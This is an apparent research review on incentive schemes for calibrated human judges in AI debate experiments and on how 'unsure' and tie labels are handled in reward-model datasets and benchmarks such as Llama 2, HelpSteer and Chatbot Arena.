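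Keeping the doubtful answers but giving them less weight worked much better. Khan and colleagues had several judges for each question, so they could try different ways of pooling the verdicts. The best methods added up the judges' confidence in each answer, or the square of that confidence, and raised accuracy after debates from 88 percent to between 95 and 98 percent. Requesters who can afford several raters per item therefore have a good reason to ask for a probability instead of offering a skip button.

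The two experiments differed in their judges, advisers, training and confidence scales, and the judges in the later one got no feedback during the main test. We therefore can't conclude that flat pay made the later judges modest while the leaderboard made the earlier ones overconfident.

In a separate project, five non-programmers from the same pool of judges tried to work out which of two outputs a piece of code would produce. All five took part in two pilots, completing 20 sessions between them in each. The researchers abandoned the design because the language models argued too badly for wrong answers on easy questions and made too many mistakes of their own on harder ones. Judges' calibration on such questions is weak evidence of how they would cope with a persuasive liar, and a trial of payment schemes would face the same difficulty.

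### When a confidence rating isn't a probability

The judges of the science-fiction stories had no prior opinions about the answers, but Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) wanted judges with strong opinions for *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*. They recruited 68 people through Prolific, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. The participants judged claims about the disease as true or false and rated their confidence from 0 to 100, both before and after hearing from GPT-4o.

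Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2 to 70.1 percent over 448 debates but fell from 61.4 to 60.0 percent over 448 consultancies. The drop came from consultancies in which the adviser argued for the wrong answer. Judges who started with the right answer kept it only about half the time when the adviser disagreed.

Judges were overconfident under both methods, especially when they reported more than 80 percent confidence. Their Brier score (lower is better) was 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after consultancies. The table converts these scores into money. It shows what the judges would have earned per claim, on average, under the quadratic rule with 20 cents at stake, compared with two people who ignore how sure they feel about each claim.

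| What the judge states | After debate | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Their actual confidence rating | 15.4¢ | 13.3¢ |
| 50% every time | 15.0¢ | 15.0¢ |
| The group's average accuracy every time | 15.8¢ | 15.2¢ |

After consultancies, the judges' confidence ratings scored worse as probabilities than a constant 50 would have. After debates, they scored slightly better than a constant 50, but still worse than stating 70 for every claim. Judges also gave more right answers after debates, but that accounts for only 0.6 cents of the 2.1-cent difference between the two formats, so debate seems to have brought confidence closer to the facts.

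The scale makes these numbers hard to interpret. On a true-or-false question, judges should never give their chosen answer less than a 50 percent chance of being right. Yet Rahman and colleagues classed initial ratings of 0 to 40 as low confidence, and judges used that range. Someone who enters 20 probably means "I'm quite unsure", but a scoring rule would treat it as an 80 percent chance that their answer is wrong. A requester who wants to pay for confidence has to ask explicitly for a probability.

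Low initial confidence was also a poor reason to exclude a judge. Judges who rated their confidence at 0 to 40 before a debate were right 76.7 percent of the time after it, compared with 70.7 percent for those who started above 70. A requester that lets raters abstain before hearing the arguments may lose the people who would have learned the most.

The conference version of *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* adds claims about climate change and reports that debate led by 4 to 10 percentage points across the two subjects. The study compared two ways of advising judges but didn't vary their pay.

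A larger experiment paid its groups differently, though not to test the effect of payment. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) analysed 507 people recruited through Prolific, each of whom judged one dispute about a scientific or technical development such as nuclear fusion. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides. Accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent in the main debate group and fell from 51.3 to 48.8 percent in the consultancy group. The debate group started below the 50 percent expected from guessing, so an unlucky start may explain some of its improvement.

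The consultancy group earned an average of £11.48 an hour and the main debate group £16.93. Two other groups read a debate, answered the question again, and then discussed it, one with other people and the other with two language models. Before the discussion, accuracy had risen by 11 points in the group that earned £17.50 an hour and by 4 points in the group that earned £10.40. The two lowest-paid groups, the consultancy group and the one that earned £10.40, improved the least.

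That pattern could easily mislead. Carro and colleagues adjusted pay as they learned how long the tasks took, and also to encourage people to turn up on time for group sessions. When a task pays a fixed amount, low hourly pay may only mean that people took longer. The gains are also uncertain with groups of this size. Still, differences in pay between groups make it harder to credit debate with the whole difference in accuracy.

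More confident judgments were again more accurate. Among people who had read a debate and answered the same question again, accuracy was 61.3 percent overall, 74 percent for ratings of at least 75, and 75 percent for ratings of at least 85. Raising the threshold from 75 to 85 therefore improved accuracy very little, and only 27.6 percent of the judgments met the higher threshold. Carro and colleagues had labelled the ends of the scale "not at all confident" and "extremely confident", so being right three times in four doesn't contradict a rating of 85 or more. If the ratings were read as probabilities, those top ratings would be at least 10 points too high.

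Because each person made only one judgment, a scoring rule would also have been a poor way to pay them. A judge's bonus would have depended almost entirely on luck, and nobody could have learned from it.

### A trial of paying for calibration

None of these experiments compared judges who were paid for calibration with judges on flat pay, so the difference between debate and consultancy can't show whether money improves stated confidence. Laboratory evidence on incentives can't settle the question either, because it is mixed and mostly comes from tasks that are shorter and simpler than reading a debate.

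A direct test would need at least three groups, with judges assigned at random and about the same average pay in each:

| Group | Hourly wage | Bonus per judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Flat pay | $35 | none |
| Paid for right answers | $25 | $2 if right |
| Paid for right answers and confidence | $25 | $1 if right, plus up to $1 under the quadratic rule |

If judges take ten minutes per question and are right 80 percent of the time, the bonuses come to about $10 an hour in both of the lower groups. The middle group is essential because any bonus might make people read more carefully, and without this group the researchers couldn't tell greater effort from greater honesty. A fourth group with flat pay and a leaderboard would be worth adding to show whether scores have any effect without bonuses.

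All judges should see the same prewritten debates and consultancies, so that no group gets better advisers by chance. Judges then can't question the debaters, but this probably matters little, because Khan and colleagues found that judges who could do so were no more accurate than those who only read the transcript. The researchers should ask everyone for the probability that answer A is right, allow 50 percent as a response, and give every group the same feedback. They should tell the third group that honesty pays best and describe the rule briefly. Nobody should lose work for disagreeing with other judges, because the threat of dismissal could influence their answers more than the bonus does.

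The main outcome should be each judge's average stated confidence minus the share of their answers that were right. This is easier to measure reliably than the calibration error that Michael and colleagues used, which tends to come out too large when each confidence band holds few judgments. But a judge who is overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones could average zero, so the researchers should also report the Brier score, accuracy, time per question, and accuracy after discarding judgments made with less than 75 percent confidence.

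The number of judges matters more than the number of questions, because people differ a lot in how overconfident they are. If overconfidence has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points across judges, and each judges 40 questions, the trial needs about 100 judges per group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 5-point change. Splitting 21 judges into two groups would reliably detect only changes of about 16 points or more. Three groups of 100 would make 12,000 judgments in about 2,000 hours, for roughly $70,000 in pay. That is large but not unreasonable, since Khan and colleagues collected 6,476 judgments over their whole project. Asking 20 questions each would cost less, even with the extra judges required, but would give people less time to learn how the payment works.

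Judges would still give up little money by exaggerating their confidence under the quadratic rule. A judge in the third group who is right 80 percent of the time but always states 95 percent gives up about 2 cents per judgment, or 14 cents an hour. If calibration improved, it would probably be because the scoring made judges think about how sure they were, in which case a smaller bonus might work just as well.

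## What happens to "unsure" labels in reward-model and evaluation datasets?

The effect of a rater's "unsure" on an AI system depends on how the developer counts it. The five common treatments are to leave the option out of the interface, delete the unsure labels, split them between the two answers, keep them as a separate category, or use them to change how much weight an item gets.

### One answer, several scores

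Suppose ten raters check the chatbot's claim that ibuprofen is safe to take with warfarin. Four think it is correct, two think it is incorrect and four are unsure. If the chatbot's score on this item is the share of votes for "correct", it depends heavily on the treatment:

| What happens to the four unsure raters | Chatbot's score |
|---|---|
| They have no "unsure" option and flip coins | 60% on average, but anywhere from 40% to 80% |
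| The developer deletes their votes | 67% |
| Each vote counts half for "correct" and half for "incorrect" | 60% |
| Their votes count against the chatbot | 40% |
| "Unsure" stays a separate category | 40% correct, 20% incorrect, 40% unsure |
| Their share lowers the item's weight | 67%, but the item counts as 0.6 of an item |

The claim is false, so the chatbot should score zero. A developer who deletes the unsure votes and records the majority verdict would label the claim "correct". If the unsure raters guessed by coin flip, "correct" would win outright 69 percent of the time. Only the separate category and the lower weight show that four in ten raters couldn't judge the claim, which is a good reason to ask a pharmacist.

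### How a reward model learns from comparisons

Reward models usually learn from pairs of replies, and most developers train them with the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. The reward model gives each reply a numerical score. If g is the score of reply A minus the score of reply B, the predicted probability that a rater prefers A is

1/(1 + e^(−g)).

A gap of 0 means a 50 percent predicted chance that the rater prefers A, a gap of 1 in A's favour means 73 percent, and a gap of 3 means 95 percent. The training loss is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the rater's choice. With a gap of 1, the loss is 0.31 if the rater chose A and 1.31 if the rater chose B. Training lowers the average loss, which moves the gap towards the value at which the predicted share of raters preferring A matches the real share.

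This loss doesn't account for ties. The simplest fix is to count a tie as half a vote for each reply, so that the loss is lowest when the gap is zero. *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization* (2024) uses this rule when there is no preference, as part of a training method taken from Christiano and colleagues (2017).

Another repair treats a tie as a third outcome. Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, use a version of Bradley-Terry that the statisticians Rao and Kupper published in 1967. It adds a tie parameter θ, which is at least 1:

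- A rater prefers A with probability e^g/(e^g + θ).
- A rater prefers B with probability 1/(1 + θe^g).
- Otherwise the rater calls it a tie.

When θ is 1, ties never happen and the model is ordinary Bradley-Terry. A larger θ makes ties more common, especially between replies with similar scores. *TODO* (2024) also builds on Rao and Kupper's work. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) applies a related model to experts' comparisons of paintings and estimates from the data how readily they call two paintings indistinguishable.

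### What a forced choice does to the scores

With a tie parameter of 2 and a true gap of 1, 57.6 percent of raters would prefer A, 15.5 percent would prefer B and 26.9 percent would call it a tie if allowed to. If the interface forces a choice and the undecided raters flip coins, A gets 71.0 percent of the votes. Ordinary Bradley-Terry training then estimates the gap as ln(71.0/29.0), or about 0.90. Counting each tie as half a vote gives the same estimate with less random noise. Deleting the ties leaves 57.6 against 15.5, which raises the estimate to 1.31.

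A loss of 10 percent does little damage by itself. Liu and colleagues show that the estimated gap always rises with the true one, so the better reply still gets the higher score. If all gaps shrink by similar proportions, a developer can compensate by weighting the reward more heavily in the final training step.

Shrinkage matters more if ties are much more common in one subject than in another. With a tie parameter of 5, about 58 percent of raters would call the same pair a tie, and forced choices would reduce the estimated gap from 1 to 0.58. If medical questions had a parameter of 5 and cooking questions had a parameter of 2, training would put too little weight on the quality of medical replies.

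The coin-flip assumption is also optimistic. Suppose undecided raters pick the longer reply instead. In the example with a parameter of 2, the estimated gap would be 1.69 if A were longer and 0.31 if B were longer. The reward model would learn to favour length, and rescaling the rewards would not remove that bias.

To test the tie model, Liu and colleagues used ties labelled by AI models because human data with ties were scarce and expensive to collect. They had Llama 3 and Qwen2 check a public dataset of more than 160,000 pairs for replies that were equally good. Llama marked 847 pairs as ties and Qwen marked 3,553. The researchers then trained language models directly on samples of these comparisons, with and without the tie model. Whichever of the two AI models had not labelled the ties judged the results, and the tie model's advantage grew with the share of ties in the sample.

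That is decent evidence that the tie model makes good use of ties once they are in the data. It can't show how people would use a tie button, and the fourfold difference between the two AI labellers suggests the use of ties depends a lot on who is labelling.

### Why a tie is not the same as ignorance

The tie model assumes that raters are undecided because the replies are close in quality. But a rater who lacks knowledge can be just as undecided when one reply is much better.

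Suppose one reply warns against combining ibuprofen and warfarin, and another says the combination is safe. Among people who know the subject, 95 percent prefer the warning, which corresponds to a reward gap of 2.94. Half of the raters know enough to judge, and the other half press "unsure". The table compares the gap a reward model would learn here with the gap in the earlier example, where undecided raters thought the replies were equally good.

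| Treatment of "unsure" | Replies seem equally good (true gap 1.00) | Raters can't judge (true gap 2.94) |
|---|---|---|
| Coin flip, or half a vote each | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| Deleted | 1.31 | 2.94 |
| Third outcome, with a tie parameter of 2 | 1.00 | 0.90 |

Deleting unsure votes gives the right answer when raters are unsure because they lack knowledge, as long as the people who know the subject have the preferences the developer wants. When raters are unsure because two replies are equally good, deletion discards evidence that the gap is small. The tie model, which counts unsure votes as ties, is exactly right for equally good replies. It makes the largest error when raters lack knowledge, because it treats their ignorance as evidence that a dangerous reply is nearly as good as a safe one.

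A developer therefore can't choose the right treatment from a label that mixes the two meanings. Several of the best-known datasets mix them.

### WebGPT, Llama 2 and Aya

OpenAI's WebGPT answered questions by searching the web. Its published dataset contains 19,578 comparisons of two answers, each with a preference score between −1 and 1. *WebGPT* (2021) treated a tie, scored 0, as a 50 percent label and used only the sign of every other score, so a faint preference counted as much as a strong one.

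For *Llama 2* (2023), Meta collected more than a million comparisons. Raters had to choose a reply and then say whether it was significantly better, better, slightly better, or "negligibly better/ unsure". The last option is similar to the button for an uncertain guess in Baldiga's pilot, because it gives the developer both a choice and a warning that the rater may be unsure. But it doesn't distinguish raters who see almost no difference from raters who don't know which reply is better.

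Meta used these ratings to set a margin, which it subtracted from the score gap before calculating the loss. In one version, the margin was 3 for "significantly better", 2 for "better", 1 for "slightly better" and 0 for "negligibly better / unsure". A "significantly better" pair therefore needed a score gap of 3 to have the same loss as an unsure pair with no gap.

With a margin of zero, an unsure label is still trained on as a preference, using the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss. Training therefore raises the score of whichever reply the unsure rater happened to pick, but less strongly than for a clear preference.

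The margins helped only slightly. With the larger margins, the reward model's accuracy rose from 79.1 to 80.7 percent on "significantly better" pairs and fell from 54.5 to 54.3 percent on unsure pairs. Accuracy close to 50 percent suggests that many of the unsure choices were nearly random, though raters with real but differing preferences could produce the same figure.

The share of preferences labeled unsure or negligible rose sharply over 14 weekly batches. Meta says this happened because its models had improved, so raters more often had to choose between two good replies. How close calls are treated therefore matters more as models get better.

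Meta later dropped the margin for Llama 3 because it helped less as the data grew. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta also filtered out pairs with similar responses before training the reward model. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the most common practice is to reduce every rating to a chosen and a rejected response, and using preference strength has never become standard.

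The multilingual Aya project offered ties but discouraged them. Under the instructions reproduced in *Aya Model* (2024), raters were to use tie labels "sparingly, only if you really can't decide". The tie labels were "Both good", "Both bad" and, in rare cases, "Incomprehensible prompt". Separating these is useful because bad replies and a meaningless question need different remedies. But a rater who understood the question and didn't know the answer had no accurate option. Following the instruction to use a tie when undecided would have led that rater to label both replies good or both bad.

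### Ties that come back after a forced choice

In NVIDIA's *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), three to five raters scored each pair of replies from −3 (the first is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), and the researchers averaged the scores. The scale had no zero, so raters could not mark a tie. The researchers wanted to reduce "sitting-on-the-fence behavior" and get raters to look closely at small differences. Raters could also choose "Neither response is valid" if both replies were so bad that picking a winner was pointless.

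For each pair, the researchers averaged the three most similar scores and rounded the result, so scores of −1, −1 and 1 became zero. They left the 22 percent of pairs that rounded to zero out of training because an average near zero suggests low confidence. That excluded about 2,000 pairs, or roughly 6,000 paid judgments at three per pair. Ties persisted despite the forced choice, but they appeared as disagreement between raters.

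This rule also admits many guesses. Suppose raters who see no difference flip a coin between −1 and 1. With three raters, all three scores agree a quarter of the time, and the pair then enters the training set as a slight preference. With four raters, at least three scores agree 62.5 percent of the time. With five, at least three scores must agree, so every such pair enters the training set. Paying for more ratings of a tied pair therefore makes the final label look clearer without adding any information. A tie button would avoid this if raters used it honestly.

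The researchers report that agreement rose from 0.489 to 0.843, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, when they kept the three most similar scores for each pair and removed pairs whose scores varied widely. Some of that rise is automatic, because keeping the most similar scores would increase agreement even if the scores were random.

Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) used the same options and averaging for more than 40,000 pairs in *HelpSteer3-Preference*. They published the pairs that averaged zero but didn't train their reward models on them. This is better than deleting them, because other researchers can handle them differently. However, a single "Neither response is valid" vote removed a pair.

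The company that supplies the raters may also affect how much they hedge. Raters from Scale AI, who handled general, science and coding questions, mostly gave firm preferences. Raters from Translated, who handled the other languages, more often chose "slightly better". Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may have trained its raters, perhaps unintentionally, to give stronger judgments, or that the multilingual questions may have been easier, so the replies really were closer in quality. A developer who used these ratings to measure confidence would need to find out which explanation is right.

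*Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) tested whether preference strength in HelpSteer3 predicts the vote of a rater left out of the calculation. The results support treating strength as informative, but they don't show that it is a calibrated measure of confidence. Comparing the final labels with the votes that produced them gave 100 percent agreement at every strength, but this check is circular, and the researchers rightly did not rely on it.

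Strength can also determine how much a pair counts in training. For HelpSteer2, Wang and colleagues tried multiplying the loss by 1, 2 or 3, so that a "much better" pair counted three times as much as a "slightly better" one. The resulting reward model scored 92.7 percent on RewardBench, a test of reward models, compared with 91.5 percent for both the ordinary loss and the margin loss. A tie with a strength of zero would have no influence under this method, whereas Meta's margin loss would still treat the rater's choice as an ordinary label.

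### Newer datasets

More recent interfaces often allow ties, but practice varies widely. The guidelines in *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026) list "Tie" and "Both Fail" as separate options, which distinguishes two good replies from two bad ones. However, neither option fits a rater who lacks the knowledge to judge.

Researchers may also record a tie that no rater reported. In *SIPO* (2025), a study of AI image generation, three groups of four people compared pairs of outputs and could choose "tie" if they saw no real difference. *SIPO* also recorded a tie when the three groups produced no majority. If one group chose the first output, another chose the second, and the third was undecided, the pair would therefore count as a tie, even if eight of the twelve people had a firm preference.

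*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) included "about the same" as an option on its five-point scale. When ten participants repeated their judgments three days later, they preferred the same reply in 68 percent of 75 comparisons. Because "slightly better" judgments were inconsistent, the researchers tested their models only on pairs marked "much better". This makes the test labels more reliable but probably also inflates the scores. In Meta's tests, the main reward model for helpfulness was right on 80.7 percent of "significantly better" pairs but only 63.2 percent of all pairs.

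### Training on the share of votes

A soft label records the share of raters who preferred a reply, so a 6 to 4 split gives a label of 60 percent. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) argues that standard Bradley-Terry training does harm by turning preferences of 51 and 99 percent into the same hard label. It recommends training with a strictly proper scoring rule, in particular the Brier score, which preserves the difference.

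Soft labels require several raters for the same pair. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) needed datasets with at least two independent judgments per reply, and reports that many public datasets don't have them. A developer with a fixed budget has to choose between more pairs and more votes per pair.

*Judging with Confidence* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways to train AI judges to predict the share of people who would prefer a reply. One judge learned from 5,000 questions with ten votes each. The other learned from 50,000 questions with one vote each, and its reward was 1 minus the Brier penalty. With Google's Gemma model as the judge, the average squared error in the predicted share was 0.097 with ten votes per question and 0.076 with one.

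Training on single votes worked because a proper scoring rule makes the true share the best prediction, even though each vote is only yes or no. The judge can learn that certain kinds of question divide people, even if it never sees the same question twice. However, the two versions also used different training methods, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of spreading out the votes. All the training votes came from another AI model playing randomly chosen characters, and real raters might share blind spots that these characters didn't have.

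A soft label also can't distinguish real disagreement from ignorance. If half of the public prefers a short explanation of diabetes and half prefers a long one, 50 percent is the right target. But raters who know nothing about warfarin and guess will produce the same 50 percent, and a judge trained on it will learn to be neutral about a dangerous answer. Raters therefore still need a "can't judge" button when a dataset uses soft labels.

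### How ties change evaluation results

Ties in evaluations raise the same issue, but their effect on the result depends on how common they are. On the website Chatbot Arena, visitors compare replies from two AI models and vote for the better one or for a tie. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) found a median tie rate of 11.4 percent among pairs of models with at least 200 decisive votes. Ties were more common between closely matched models.

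Suppose one model wins 55 percent of the decisive votes, and 11.4 percent of all votes are ties. Its score is 55 percent if ties are dropped, 54.4 percent if each tie counts as half a win, and 48.7 percent if ties count as losses, which makes the other model the winner. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* recalculated the Arena results in these three ways. With each method, the typical difference between closely matched models stayed small and still took thousands of votes to detect. So a developer can't make up for having too few votes by changing how ties are counted.

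Ties matter more in small studies where people often see no difference. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), people compared 96 pairs of conversations and marked 39 as equally good. An AI judge's ranking matched the human preference in 41 of the other 57 pairs, or 72 percent. Counting each tie as half a match would lower the figure to 63 percent, and counting ties as failures would lower it to 43 percent. The paper states clearly that 72 percent applies only where people saw a difference, but a reader who missed that could easily think the judge was dependable on all 96 pairs.

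Evaluations with AI judges have no settled convention for ties either. *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy* (2026) counts a tie as half a win. *Open Rubric System* (2026) runs each comparison twice, swapping the order of the replies, and records a tie if the verdicts differ. Such a tie shows that the judge was inconsistent, which is closer to doubt than to a finding that the replies were equally good.

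RewardBench 2, a later version of the reward-model test, includes questions with several correct answers. One might be "Name a vitamin that dissolves in fat", where A, D, E and K are all correct and C is wrong. *RewardBench 2* (2025) combines two conditions in its score for these questions. Every correct answer must score higher than every wrong one, and the margin between correct and wrong answers must be larger than the spread among the correct ones. A reward model that gives vitamin A 3.0, K 1.0 and C 0.8 would meet the first condition but fail the second, because its scores for two equally correct answers differ by 2.0, while K scores only 0.2 higher than C.

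Some researchers leave these questions out. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) excludes them because they don't fit its evaluation, which cuts the benchmark from 1,865 cases to 1,763. *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026) also excludes them, and in the remaining cases it counts a tie for the top score as wrong, even if one of the tied answers is correct.

Leaving them out can change which system comes first. Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, report these results for their best system and for Skywork, an existing reward model:

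| System | Score on ties | Average with ties | Average without ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best system of Weng and colleagues | 97.3 | 85.1 | 82.7 |
| Skywork | 81.2 | 84.1 | 84.7 |

Either system's developer could truthfully report a lead. These questions usefully test whether a scoring system recognises equally correct answers, but not how it handles a human rater's doubt.

### What the treatment means for pay

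A requester should decide how to treat "unsure" labels before setting the payment for them, because the treatment determines what the money buys. Under the scheme that pays 14 cents for "unsure", the medical rater with no idea about 40 answers out of 100 costs the requester $5.60 in honest abstentions. If the developer deletes those labels, the $5.60 has kept about 20 wrong guesses out of the dataset, at 28 cents each. That may be good value for a benchmark that relies on a single verdict per item. But the developer has also lost the list of questions that a pharmacist should check, which may have been worth more than the clean data.

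Paying for an "unsure" label is a waste if the developer would have discarded the item anyway, for instance because the other raters disagreed. It can do harm under a rule like HelpSteer3's, where one such vote removes a pair. If five raters each cast that vote independently on 5 percent of pairs, the developer loses 23 percent of the dataset. If a bonus raises the rate to 10 percent, the loss rises to 41 percent, and most of the deleted votes are ordinary preferences that the requester also paid for.

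Splitting "unsure" votes half and half treats a rater who was paid to admit ignorance as if they had judged the two replies equally good. In the warfarin comparison, splitting the votes this way would help shrink the learned gap from 2.94 to 0.97.

Separate buttons for "equally good" and "I can't judge" would prevent this mistake. The developer could treat the first as a tie, and could leave the second out of the training loss and send the item to someone better qualified. The two buttons should pay the same, or raters would have a reason to pick the better-paid one whatever they thought. Bonuses based on gold questions with an obvious winner can't reward either button, so the requester would also need some gold pairs that are equal, such as two replies that differ only in trivial wording.
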